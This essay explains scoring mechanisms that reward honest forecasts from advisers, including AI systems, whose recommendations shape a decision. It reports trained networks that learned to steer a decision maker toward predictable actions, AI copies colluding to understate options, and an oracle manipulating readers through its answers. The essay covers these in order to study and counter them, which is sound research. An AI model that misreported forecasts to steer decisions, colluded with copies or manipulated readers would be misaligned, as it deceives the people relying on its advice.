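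So no forecaster may profit when the project fails. Suppose someone sells a share at 0.6, promising to pay the buyer whatever utility the company obtains. If the company takes an action worth 0.6, the seller expects to break even, and if it takes one worth 0.3, the seller expects to gain 0.3. Ordinary prediction markets depend on such short selling to lower prices that are too high. Decision markets with random choices and weighted payments can allow it too, but a company that always follows the best-looking recommendation has to forbid it. If that company is listed, it also has to stop its advisers from selling its stock short elsewhere.

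Pay also can't depend, as it does in a prediction market, on how much a forecaster's report changed the company's mind. Suppose that before asking its forecaster, the company planned to build solar, with an expected utility of 0.6. The forecaster may find that the plan is sound, or that the solar site is useless and wind, which looked poor, is worth 0.6. The second finding is far more valuable to the company, but the expected pay has to be the same. If overturning the plan paid extra, a forecaster who found that solar was worth 0.60 and wind 0.59 would recommend wind for the extra money.

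As a result, the company has to pay people who tell it nothing new. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest limiting the waste by deciding in advance how much each forecaster's information is likely to be worth. Suppose wind is certain to be worth 0.5, while solar is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 1.0, and a forecaster can find out which. The company would otherwise build solar and expect 0.6, but with the forecaster's help it can choose the better option each time and expect 0.75. The information is therefore worth 0.15 before anyone knows what it is, and the company can offer shares in proportion to that figure, whatever the forecaster later reports. To do this, the company needs a good idea of what each forecaster might find, which a market would not require.

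There are exceptions when the company knows more about what each forecaster knows. In another of their examples, one forecaster sometimes knows for certain which action is best, and the company always follows any advice that forecaster gives. A second forecaster, who knows the full distribution of results for every action, then has no influence on the choice. The company can pay the first in shares and the second with an ordinary quadratic score for forecasting the result of the recommended action.

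The same division of labour can get around the limit to averages. One forecaster recommends and owns shares, and another forecasts the full range of results without affecting the decision. But if the company would cancel a plant after seeing an alarming forecast, the second forecaster has some influence over the decision and again has an incentive to steer it.

### Who decides what the result was worth

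A company that cares only about profit can get y from its accounts. When a city chooses a transport plan or a patient chooses a treatment, someone has to decide what the result was worth. Hudson objects that the scheme requires decision makers to specify their utility function, which is often difficult. He adds that it can fail when outcomes change the decision maker's values or ability to report them honestly, and that the probabilities the scheme doesn't elicit can be useful in themselves.

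One reply to the first objection is that nobody has to write down a utility function in advance. The city can wait until the transport plan has run for five years and then give the result a mark out of ten. It only has to value the outcome it experienced, rather than every possible outcome, and the forecaster only has to predict the mark.

This moves the difficulty to the forecaster, who needs to know what the city would think of every plan. If the city prefers to judge the plans itself, it can ask for a full distribution of outcomes under each one, calculate the expected utilities, choose the plan with the highest, and pay by the share formula with that utility as m. The city then has to value outcomes before they happen, but it still doesn't have to tell the forecaster how it values them.

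Keeping the city's values private can even improve the forecasts. The forecaster who is certain of the middle of three outcomes but reports probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 loses nothing if the city values the outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the city instead values the middle one at 0.7, it calculates an expected utility of 0.6 from the report when the true figure is 0.7, and the forecaster loses 0.005. Someone who doesn't know how the city will value the outcomes therefore has a reason to report the whole distribution accurately. The theorem about averages doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a single utility function, known in advance. However, the incentive is weak and disappears once the forecaster can guess the city's values.

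Scoring after the fact does not answer Hudson's second objection. The forecaster is paid according to the client's mark, and so recommends the plan that will get the best mark. Suppose one investment manager would produce a result worth 0.6, and another would produce one worth 0.3 but hide the losses well enough for the client to judge it at 0.7. Under m · y − m²/2, the forecaster expects 0.18 from recommending the first and 0.245 from recommending the second. Delaying payment further would help if the client eventually discovered the losses, but no delay helps if the action permanently changes what the client can see or what the client wants.

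The person giving the mark has a conflict of interest too. Shares pay more when the mark is higher, so a city that pays the forecaster out of its own budget saves money by understating how good the result was. A forecaster who expects this will buy fewer shares. Basing the mark on audited profits or using an outside judge can reduce the problem, but the judge needs to know what the city values.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* calculates how much an adviser can influence the judge before a payment scheme stops reliably rewarding honesty. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment, and let ε be the most by which the adviser's own report can shift the probability of any verdict, once the decision is fixed. The judge may be too harsh on an honest report and too generous to a false one, so the advantage of honesty can shrink by as much as 2Lε. Suppose the adviser owns a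 fixed share c of a utility between 0 and 1, and is choosing between plans worth 0.60 and 0.55. Honesty earns 0.05c more, but the judge's errors can reduce that advantage by up to 2cε, so honesty is guaranteed to earn more only if ε is below 2.5 percentage points. A larger share doesn't raise this limit, because it increases the reward for fooling the judge in the same proportion as the reward for honesty.

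These problems are serious when results are hard to judge, but much less serious when an independent measure such as profit or survival captures most of what the decision maker wants. Hudson's own alternative, which pays forecasters for being more accurate than one another, does not require anyone to rate how good the result is. But the decision maker still has to compare the forecasts before acting. When each forecast covers thousands of possible outcomes, comparing them all may be harder than judging the one outcome that occurs.

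## Paying forecasters for beating each other

If the company doesn't want to choose at random or put a value on the result, it can hire two forecasters who know the same things and pay each for being more accurate than the other. Hudson proves that symmetric scores, which fail with a single forecaster under the max rule, work when forecasters compete this way, and that the company can then take the best action every time.

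### The zero-sum score

Each forecaster submits a complete table. The company takes an action, sees the result, and applies an ordinary symmetric score s, such as the logarithmic score, to every forecast for that action. Forecaster i receives

S_i = s(p_i, ω) − the average of s(p_j, ω) over the other forecasters,

where p_i is i's forecast for the action taken. The payments always add up to zero. (The company can add a flat fee to make taking part worthwhile.)

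A single forecaster expected G(q) − d(p, q), the honest score minus the penalty for misreporting, and steered the company because G differs between actions. Suppose now that Ann and Ben compete and share the belief q about the action taken. G(q) appears in both of their scores and cancels, so Ann expects

d(p_Ben, q) − d(p_Ann, q),

which is Ben's penalty minus her own. If Ben is honest, Ann can't expect more than zero from any action, and she gets zero by being honest too. A plant whose result is easy to predict would raise her score, but it would raise Ben's by the same amount.

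The company also needs a decision rule for when the tables differ. In Hudson's main version, the company considers only the most favourable report on each action and takes the action whose report is best. Hudson calls this the optimistic-max rule. If Ann gives solar a 0.2 chance and Ben gives it 0.5, the company uses 0.5 for solar.

In the earlier example, where solar had a 0.5 chance of success and wind 0.25, a single forecaster gained 0.13 in natural-log units by understating solar's chance. With two forecasters, a forecaster who tells the same lie loses money.

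| Reports | Company builds | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Solar | 0 | 0 |
| Ann puts solar at 0.2, Ben is honest | Solar | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Ann puts wind at 0.51, Ben is honest | Wind | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| Both put solar at 0.2 | Wind | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the company builds the worse plant and neither forecaster loses anything, but either could do better by switching to an honest report on solar. The company would then build solar, and the forecaster who switched would expect to gain 0.22 from the other's error.

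### Why the company gets the best plant

An equilibrium is a set of reports that no forecaster can improve on by changing only their own. Everyone reporting honestly is an equilibrium, since nobody can expect more than zero against honest rivals. Hudson's main theorem shows that the company takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, not only the honest one. Ignoring ties, the proof for two forecasters has four steps.

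1. In equilibrium, both forecasters expect exactly zero. Either could copy the other's table and be certain of zero, so neither accepts less, and because the scores add up to zero, neither can get more.
2. Nobody makes an action look better than the best action really is. If somebody did, the company would take an action with an exaggerated forecast. The forecaster with the less favourable report on that action could then report it honestly without changing the company's choice, and would expect a positive score. That contradicts step 1.
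3. Nobody understates the best action. If Ben did, Ann could report it honestly. By step 2 nothing else looks better, so the company would take it, and Ann would profit from Ben's error. That again contradicts step 1.
4. The company therefore takes the best action. With the action settled, each forecaster faces an ordinary strictly proper score and reports honestly.

The proof uses the company's preferences only to rank the forecasts, so it works for any consistent ranking. For example, the hospital that preferred tossing a coin could get that recommendation from two competing forecasters, though not from one.

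The theorem doesn't guarantee honest forecasts for the other actions, but it limits how inaccurate they can be, and Hudson points out that the limit depends on the scoring rule. Suppose wind has a 25% chance of success and Ben puts it below about 8%. Ann can then claim that the chance is just above 50%, so that the company builds wind. Under the logarithmic score, her forecast has a better expected score than Ben's, even though it is also badly wrong, so Ben's report can't be part of an equilibrium. Under the quadratic score, Ben could say that wind was certain to fail and Ann would have no profitable reply.

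Conversely, Hudson proves that if a symmetric score can be made quasi-strictly proper for every consistent ranking a decision maker might have, it must be a zero-sum score of this kind, apart from an added amount that a forecaster's own report can't affect. A symmetric score contains no information about which outcomes are good, so if it left honest forecasters with any preference between two actions, some decision maker would have the opposite preference. Hudson concludes that training AI systems is unlikely to produce an incentive for honest advice by accident, so developers would have to build it in. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric scores, such as Othman and Sandholm's.

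### Believing the more favourable report

Under the optimistic-max rule, the company has to ignore every warning that another forecaster contradicts. If Ann says that wind is almost certain to fail and Ben gives it a 60% chance of success, the company must act as though Ann had said nothing. In equilibrium this never matters, but the threat of being ignored keeps the forecasters honest. Hudson accepts that a decision maker may be unwilling to discard half of the information.

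It would be worse if the company believed the gloomier report. Ben could say solar was certain to fail, and then nothing Ann reported would make solar look better than wind. The company would build wind, both forecasters would score zero, and neither could gain by changing their report.

Averaging the two reports is a more natural compromise. Hudson proves that it works with exactly two forecasters, provided that the company's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, as expected-utility preferences do. (Under this axiom, mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.) With three forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose the true chances of success are 90% for solar and 80% for wind, but all three forecasters report 0% for solar and 80% for wind. If one of them switches to 100% for solar and 0% for wind, the averages become 33% and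 53%, so the company still builds wind. Two forecasters acting together could get solar built and profit from the third's error. If they can't cooperate, the company can restore the result by occasionally leaving one forecaster out of the average.

Hudson offers two further rules. Under the first, the company picks a forecaster at random and does what that person's table recommends. In equilibrium all the tables recommend the same plant, so the random choice doesn't affect which one it builds. Under the second, the company always tests an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This strictly rewards honesty for every action, since any lie leads to a test. But if the forecasters differ even slightly by accident, the company takes an action regardless of its preferences.

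### Random choices among acceptable plants

A company that wants accurate forecasts for several plants can still randomize, but it no longer has to give every plant a chance of being built. Suppose it rules out any plant with a forecast below 30%, builds the best of the rest with probability 95%, and divides the remaining 5% among the others. A decision market using this rule would not be strictly proper, because the rule lacks full support. Hudson shows that two competing forecasters will report honestly on every plant that has a chance of being built, and that the company will build each plant with the same probability as if it had known the truth.

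The result assumes the optimistic treatment of disagreements and three other conditions. A better forecast for a plant must not cause the company to rule that plant out, and a worse forecast for a plant must not cause it to rule out a different one. If the forecast for an excluded plant changes but the plant stays excluded, the probabilities of choosing the other plants must stay the same. The 30% cutoff meets all three conditions. The doctor who asks specialists about two treatments could likewise randomize only among treatments that seem acceptable, so the doctor never has to promise to give a terrible one.

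The company doesn't have to divide payments by the probability of its choice, or even know that probability exactly. Leaving out the division avoids very large payments but weakens the incentive. Suppose solar has a 50% chance and wind 40%, and both forecasters put wind at 20%, so the company excludes it. Ann can correct the forecast and expects to gain 0.10 if the company builds wind. If the chance of that is only 5%, her expected gain from the correction is about 0.005. Inverse-probability weighting would keep her expected gain at 0.10, but the payment would be 20 times as large when the company builds wind.

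### Searching a long list of actions

If the actions in a table are vague, forecasters can steer the outcome. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, which changes the outcome being forecast. Listing every dish at every restaurant removes most of this influence, but makes the table enormous.

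The diner can search the list by repeatedly halving it. The forecasters first predict what will happen if the final choice comes from each half. The diner keeps the half with the better prediction and repeats the process, so a list of a million actions takes about 20 comparisons. The forecasters have to anticipate the later rounds, but an honest forecaster expects to earn zero from each of them, and so gains nothing by steering the search towards a particular round.

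Hudson proves that a single comparison can be enough. A forecaster first predicts which action the diner will take, and the competing forecasters then compare that action with all the others taken together. This shifts work from the diner to the forecasters, who have to find the best dish and know the diner's tastes well enough to recognise it.

### When the forecasters know different things

The theorems assume that all the forecasters have the same beliefs, and the cancellation depends on this assumption. Suppose Ann and Ben both correctly give solar a 50% chance. Ann knows that wind has a 25% chance, but Ben wrongly believes it has a 60% chance. If both report honestly, the company builds wind under the optimistic-max rule, and Ann expects to gain 0.25 from Ben's mistake. She could get solar built instead by exaggerating its chance to just above 60%, but she would then expect to lose 0.02,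 so she reports honestly and lets the company build wind.

Averaging the reports restores the original incentive to lie. If both forecasters are honest, the average forecast for wind is 42.5%, the company builds solar, and Ann earns nothing. If Ann instead puts solar at 34%, its average falls to 42%, so the company builds wind and never tests her solar forecast. She again expects to earn 0.25.

Competition also encourages differences of this kind. A forecaster who knows only what the rival knows expects to earn nothing, so each has a reason to find out something the other doesn't know. Hudson leaves unequal information to later work, and considers it less of a worry when both forecasters are copies of one AI model. Oesterheld and Conitzer have one forecaster own shares and another predict the result. This division of labour doesn't need shared beliefs, but somebody has to say how good the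 result was.

Forecasters can collude to choose the company's plant, though not to take more money from the company, because their scores always add up to zero. If Ann and Ben both want wind for some outside reason, they can both understate solar without losing any money. Each would gain 0.22 by breaking the agreement, so it holds only if they trust each other or the outside reward is larger. Two copies of the same program might not even need an agreement. The proof assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed, but a program that expected its copy to report the same thing would expect a score of zero from any report, true or false.

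### Why a subsidized market still rewards steering

A trader in a decision market also earns the difference between two scores, in this case the score of the trader's forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. The expected gain from moving a price from r to p is d(r, q) − d(p, q), which is Ann's formula with the old price in place of Ben's report. The company's subsidy is the amount it expects to lose to traders who improve on its opening prices.

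The old price is more wrong about some plants than others. If both markets open at 50%, and the true chances are again 50% for solar and 25% for wind, the last trader can earn nothing from solar and 0.13 from wind under the logarithmic score. The trader therefore understates solar's chance so that the company builds wind. When Ann's rival is an honest forecaster with the same knowledge, the rival's forecasts contain no errors for her to exploit, so she has no reason to prefer either plant.

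A company could remove the subsidy and score its traders against one another. But people use markets mainly to combine different traders' information, and when traders have different information, they can again have an incentive to steer the decision.

### Training a forecaster against its own copy

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulated decision problem with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the context. Another network, with random settings, set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences read the forecasts optimistically and was more likely to take actions that looked better.

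Training adjusts a network in small steps along the gradient, the direction that improves its score. Hudson included each forecast's effect on the decision in the gradient, so the basic setup directly rewarded steering. One group of networks trained this way with the ordinary logarithmic score. The others used the zero-sum score in one of two ways. In the "exact" version, the network competed against an identical copy. In the other, Hudson switched off random parts of the network (a technique called dropout) so that it produced two slightly different forecasts.

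The networks with the ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving at about the time the fall began. With either zero-sum version of the score, accuracy improved both for the actions taken and across all eight, and the decision maker's results kept improving. The differences from the ordinary score were statistically significant.

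The success of the exact version follows almost directly from the algebra. The part of the gradient that rewards steering is multiplied by the difference between the two scores, and identical copies have identical scores, so that part is always zero. The rest of the gradient is practically the same as in training with the effect on the decision left out. The dropout version is a better test because its forecasts differ, though only by small random amounts. Unlike Ann, who knows more about wind, neither forecaster consistently knows something that the other doesn't.

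In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. The exact version reduced the steering about as much as training with the effect on the decision removed. The dropout version worked faster, ended with more accurate forecasts and gave the decision maker better results than removing the effect did, but its advantage over the exact version was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that when the two forecasts differ, the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision maker takes a neglected action, and that this restarts stalled training. The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, or gave only the better half of the actions any chance of being chosen.

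### Which outcomes the company needs to hear about

Competition can also make long forecasts easier to compare. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses two forecasters to shorten the list of outcomes. One forecaster groups the outcomes, and the company sees only the total probability of each group.

In one example, a company chooses between its old software and a new version, and treats the outcomes in a group as equally likely.

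| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance with old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance with new software | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

With all four outcomes listed, the old software is worth 7.60 and the new version 7.45. If the forecaster combines the two good outcomes, the values become 7.90 and 7.38, so the company still keeps the old software. If the forecaster also combines the two kinds of failure, the values become 7.40 and 7.75, and the company switches to the new version because it can no longer see how often that version fails badly.

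Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably get a suitable grouping from one forecaster. Sometimes the best report puts everything in one group, because no further detail would change the decision, so that report must get the highest score. But a forecaster would also submit it when it leaves out something important, because the company would see only the result of the action it took.

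Their second-opinion mechanism lets another forecaster split the groups further. Let S₁ be the simplicity of the first grouping and S₂ that of the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first forecaster receives 2S₁ − S₂ and the second receives S₂ − 2S₁. If the split changes the company's decision, the first forecaster also pays the second 4, which is more than either could receive from the simplicity scores.

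Suppose a report with two groups has a simplicity of 0.6, one with three has 0.4 and one with four has 0.2. If Ann combines the two kinds of failure, Ben will separate them. The company then changes its decision, and Ann ends up with −3.2. If she combines only the good outcomes, nothing Ben can add will change the decision. He loses 0.4 by repeating her grouping and 0.6 by splitting it, so he repeats it and she gets 0.4. In equilibrium, Ann reports the simplest grouping that leads to a decision no further detail could change.

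A longer version gives Ann a rebuttal. She can split Ben's groups again, and she cancels her penalty if this changes the decision back. This leads her to report the simplest grouping that produces the decision the company would make with full information. In the software example, that is a single group containing everything. The company learns nothing from it and keeps the old software by default, which happens to be the right decision. The second-opinion version is better for a decision maker who wants to understand the choice.

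Both versions assume that the company already has honest forecasts. To get honest forecasts too, Hudson and colleagues combine the second-opinion mechanism with zero-sum scoring and make the accuracy payments large enough to outweigh anything a forecaster could gain by changing the decision with a false forecast.

### Pixels and unit tests

Hudson and colleagues first tried the second-opinion rewards on images of handwritten digits. A model chose which pixels to reveal to a judge, a separate network that had to identify the digit. After training, the model revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels, and the judge was right 98.6% of the time. When one set of pixels had to work for two images, the average was 54.3 pixels, with the same accuracy per digit.

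The judge usually reached the right answer from those pixels, but revealing more of the image could often change that answer. In a separate check on single digits, the researchers added up to 32 pixels, chosen to change the judge's decision. Only 40.7% of the selections both withstood these additions and matched the judge's decision on the full image. Training with harsher penalties and a stricter definition of a changed decision raised this to 90.6%, but the average selection grew from 31.4 pixels to 71.5.

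The other experiments used language models. A model saw two Python solutions to the same problem and wrote unit tests, which are short checks that a program gives the right output for a particular input. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, couldn't see the code and used the test results to decide which solution was better. When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 5 for tests, it wrote nearly 14 on average. Insistent requests for brevity reduced this to just under two, but made the tests less useful to the judge. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal game did better than the ordinary prompts on both counts. With one rebuttal prompt, the model wrote 2.5 tests on average and the judge chose correctly 86% of the time. No opponent replied, so this experiment shows how well the model responds to a description of the incentives, rather than what competition produces.

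The researchers also trained eight open models with the second-opinion rewards. A copy of each model, which could see the code, served as its judge. The table shows the results on new problems. It gives the judge's accuracy only on pairs where one solution was clearly better.

| Model | Tests before training | Tests after | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
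| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Five of the eight models wrote significantly fewer tests. The smallest wrote more, and Hudson and colleagues think it was too weak to learn the game, while the largest already did well without training. They conclude that the shorter lists of tests mostly didn't leave out important information, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the lists got shorter. The judge's accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, although only Nemotron 3 Nano's drop was statistically significant. A judge that can read the code may also choose correctly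 even when the tests leave something out.

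## Scoring forecasts on outcomes the decision cannot change

The energy company can score its forecasters on something other than a plant's profits, which puts them in nearly the same position as a meteorologist, who can't change the weather. Suppose the company has already commissioned a site survey and locked away the results, so no forecast can change them. Forecasters predict what the survey found, the company pays them for accuracy, and then it builds the plant that looks best.

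*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes three mechanisms that work this way. In each, forecasters predict a proxy, which is evidence that the company can check and that tends to be favourable when an action would succeed. The company can then always choose the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues' proof that decision markets need random choices doesn't rule this out, because it concerns forecasters paid according to the result of the action taken.

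### Forecasting the company's own survey

In the first mechanism, the company has its own evidence about one of the plants. Forecasters take turns to state, for every plant, the chance that this evidence is favourable. Each receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the previous one, as in a market scoring rule. The company then combines the final forecasts with its own evidence and decides.

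The forecasters must not know which plant the evidence is about. The company can score only the forecasts for that plant, so a forecaster who knew the company had surveyed the solar site would have no reason to forecast carefully for wind. The company therefore still needs some randomness in choosing which site to survey, but surveying the worse site costs far less than building on it.

Take the earlier market that put solar's chance of a profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5, while the last trader believed that solar had only a 1/3 chance. Suppose the company has surveyed both sites, and each survey is right two times in three, which is the accuracy Wang and Pfeiffer use in their simulations. A plant with chance q of making a profit gets a favourable survey with probability

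(2/3)q + (1/3)(1 − q) = 1/3 + q/3.

The market's forecasts of a favourable survey are therefore 5/9 for solar and 7/15 for wind, and the trader's own forecast for solar is 4/9. To claim that wind is sure to fail, the trader would have to cut the wind forecast to 1/3.

| What the last trader does | Expected gain under the max rule with refunds | Expected gain when scored on the surveys |
|---|---|---|
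| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects solar | 0 | 0.025 |
| Corrects solar and claims that wind is sure to fail | 0.222 | −0.011 |

The honest correction now pays even if it leads the company to build wind, and the lie loses money because the company can check it against a wind survey whichever plant it builds.

Forecasters have to predict the survey's result, not the plant's success. In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, a forecaster with one favourable signal raises the forecast from 50% to 67%. But 67% is the chance that the action succeeds. The chance that a second signal of the same quality is also favourable is 5/9, or about 56%. Under the quadratic score, reporting 56% earns 0.006 on average, while reporting 67% loses 0.019. To recover the chance of a profit, the company has to subtract 1/3 from the final forecast and multiply the result by 3.

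Wang and Pfeiffer tested this mechanism with three learning programs as forecasters and a decision maker that also learned. After about five million rounds, the decision maker chose as well as a statistical model that could see all the signals. It needed those rounds partly to learn what a forecast about its own signal implied about success, and it chose partly at random while learning. A company that faces such a choice only once would need to know the survey's accuracy beforehand.

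### Borrowing somebody else's evidence

A company with no evidence of its own can get a proxy from an adviser. In the second mechanism, one adviser receives a share of the company's result and announces their private signal, and everybody else forecasts that signal. The share gives the adviser a reason to want a good choice, and so to announce the signal truthfully. The company can pay the forecasters at once, but must wait for the chosen plant's result to pay the adviser.

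The adviser must not trade in the market or tip off anyone who does. If the market puts the chance of a favourable solar signal at 5/9, a trader who knows the signal in advance gains at least 0.395, about sixteen times what the honest trader expected in the example. A tip-off also makes the forecasts useless, because they then contain only what the adviser was about to announce anyway.

The third mechanism doesn't need a result. Two forecasters, called peers, announce their signals, and the company rewards them for agreeing. The others forecast one of the peers' signals. To stop the peers from always giving the same answer, the company uses their announcements on earlier tasks to estimate how often they would agree by chance, and subtracts that rate from their reward. If signals are right two times in three and the probability for each plant starts at 50%, honest peers agree 5/9 of the time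 on the same plant and half the time on unrelated plants, so their average reward is 1/18. Peers who always say "favourable" agree every time on both the same plant and unrelated ones, so their reward is zero.

Two peers who both reverse their signals would also earn 1/18. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that no amount of data on agreement can distinguish this reversal from honesty. The company needs to know at least one other fact, such as whether most of the plants in the whole set would succeed. Liu and Chen also cite experiments with earlier schemes of this type, known as peer prediction, in which people settled on dishonest strategies more often than honest ones. These problems make the third mechanism the most fragile, though it may be the only option when results take decades to arrive.

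### Weak proxies and shared mistakes

An inaccurate survey reduces the reward for good information. If the survey is right with probability a, a forecaster's expected gain is (2a − 1)² times what it would be if the company could score forecasts on the plant itself. The table shows this for the trader who corrects solar. The last column gives the number of independent trades needed for the standard deviation of the average gain to fall to the expected gain.

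| How often the survey is right | Expected gain | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.222 | 8 |
| 90% | 0.142 | 13 |
| 67% | 0.025 | 80 |
| 55% | 0.002 | 900 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

With a survey that is right 55% of the time, this trader's reward is therefore as noisy as in a weighted decision market where the company builds solar 1% of the time. Using the survey does, however, mean that the company never has to deliberately build the worse plant.

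Liu and Chen's surrogate score restores the full incentive. Let e₁ be the chance that the survey is unfavourable when the plant would succeed, and e₀ the chance that it is favourable when the plant would fail. After a favourable survey, a forecaster who gives the plant a chance p of success receives

[(1 − e₀) S(p, success) − e₁ S(p, failure)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀),

and after an unfavourable one the two errors and the two outcomes change places. On average this equals the ordinary score on the plant's true result, so forecasters can report the chance of a profit directly. With both errors at 1/3, the trader again expects 0.222, but wins or loses 2 instead of 0.22, and still needs 80 trades. When the errors add up to 1, the survey contains no information and the formula divides by zero.

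The company also has to know the error rates. Suppose it thinks the survey is right 67% of the time, but a forecaster knows the figure is 90%. If the forecaster gives the plant a 60% chance of success, they do best by reporting 74%. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove a similar result for proxies that are themselves probabilities, such as an average of other people's forecasts. Scoring a forecast directly against such a proxy with the quadratic rule is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is right on average. They note that a forecaster must know the direction of the bias to exploit it.

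Mistakes that affect the proxy but not the plant are more dangerous, because accurate forecasters earn money by predicting them. Suppose the surveyor uses an out-of-date wind map. A forecaster knows that the wind farm has only a 20% chance of profit, but that the map makes a favourable survey 60% likely. The forecaster does best by reporting 60%, which the company converts into an 80% chance of profit. The company then builds the wrong plant, even though everyone forecast the survey honestly. Wang and Pfeiffer exclude this case by assuming that, apart from independent errors, each signal depends only on whether the action would succeed.

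The company can cheat as well. In the example, it must pay the last trader 0.22 if the solar survey is unfavourable, and it collects 0.22 if the survey is favourable. If nobody else can see the survey, the company saves 0.44 by reporting an unfavourable result as favourable. Wang and Pfeiffer assume that it doesn't lie. Giving a third party a sealed copy of the survey before trading opens would make that assumption easier to believe.

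### A label that the report cannot move

*Beyond Self-Resolution* states the general condition behind these schemes and calls it action-neutrality. An adviser's report must not change the probability distribution of the "label", the paper's term for whatever the company scores the report against. If this condition holds, the adviser is in the same position as the meteorologist, and any strictly proper score rewards honesty, provided that the adviser has no other interest in the decision.

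An honest audit of the chosen plant's profits doesn't meet this condition, because even if the adviser has no influence over the auditors, the report determines which plant they audit. The condition fails whenever the company follows the advice without any randomness and sees only the chosen plant's result. A proxy scheme can fail in the same way if the company, to save money, surveys only the site with the higher forecast. If the trader honestly corrects the solar forecast, wind takes the lead and the company never surveys the solar site, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead claims that wind is sure to fail, solar stays ahead and the trader earns 0.025, which restores the original incentive to lie at a ninth of its former size.

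The same paper treats the known remedies as interchangeable ways of building a suitable label, and lists the main risks of each source.

| Source of the label | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Result of the chosen action | The adviser influences which result the company sees |
| Random choice of action | The company sometimes takes a worse action |
| Proxy or independent audit | It measures the wrong thing, or stops tracking what matters |
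| Report by a peer or a later forecaster | Collusion, shared errors, influence over who the peer is |
| Zero-sum joint score | Coalitions, forecasters who see each other's reports, refusal to take part |

It also includes rules that compensate advisers for their own stake in the decision.

The classification fits proxies well, as it does random choice with inverse-probability weighting, which gives a forecaster the same expected score as testing every action. It fits zero-sum scoring less well, because Ann's report still determines which plant's result the company uses to score her, and only the accompanying change in Ben's score removes her reason to exploit this. A share in the profits fits worse still, since it works because a better recommendation leads to a better result. Action-neutrality is therefore sufficient for honesty but not necessary. The paper's more general theorem requires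 only that honesty earn more than any lie.

An adviser's small influence on the label matters less if the company sometimes uses a label that is harder to influence. In the earlier example of an adviser with a fixed share, honesty was guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the adviser could shift the judge's verdict by less than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the adviser can shift it by 4 points. *Beyond Self-Resolution* proves that random audits, in which an incorruptible judge decides the case, reduce this influence in proportion to the share of cases audited. Auditing slightly more than 37.5% of cases therefore restores the guarantee. The adviser must not be able to predict or affect which cases the company audits, or they would lie only in the others.

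### Answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use a random draw to decide whether anyone reads the forecast. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions, and they worry that a very capable one could choose answers that manipulate its readers. With a small probability ε, the system hides their counterfactual oracle's answer from everyone, an event they call an erasure. An automatic process later scores the hidden answer against the real outcome. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle receives zero.

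The oracle's expected reward is ε times its expected score in a world where nobody has seen the answer. Neither ε nor that world depends on the answer, so a proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The score depends only on the second, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the first.

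For a company choosing a plant, an erasure means deciding without advice. If it then always builds solar, the oracle has no reason to forecast wind accurately. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors actually try the treatment when an erasure occurs. To learn about both plants, the company has to choose between them at random after each erasure. With ε at 2% and equal chances, the oracle expects

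0.01 × (its score on solar + its score on wind),

whatever it reports. This is a random decision rule in which each forecast has a fixed 1% chance of being tested, so the company doesn't need to weight the payments. On the other 98% of occasions it can follow the max rule.

Weighted decision markets also use results from the occasions when the company follows the forecasts, while the oracle discards them. However, weighting corrects only for the report's effect on which action the company takes. It assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome in any other way, but a forecast of a bank run can cause one without anybody changing a policy. Erasure removes both effects, so the oracle gains protection in return for the results it discards.

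### When unread occasions are rare or unusual

A company that builds one plant a year and erases 2% of its answers would score one forecast every fifty years on average. Even if it made many decisions, the reward for correcting the solar forecast would be as noisy as in a weighted market with a 1% chance of building solar. Each erasure also leaves the company without advice it has paid for. It can't simply ask a second oracle, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the first oracle would anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

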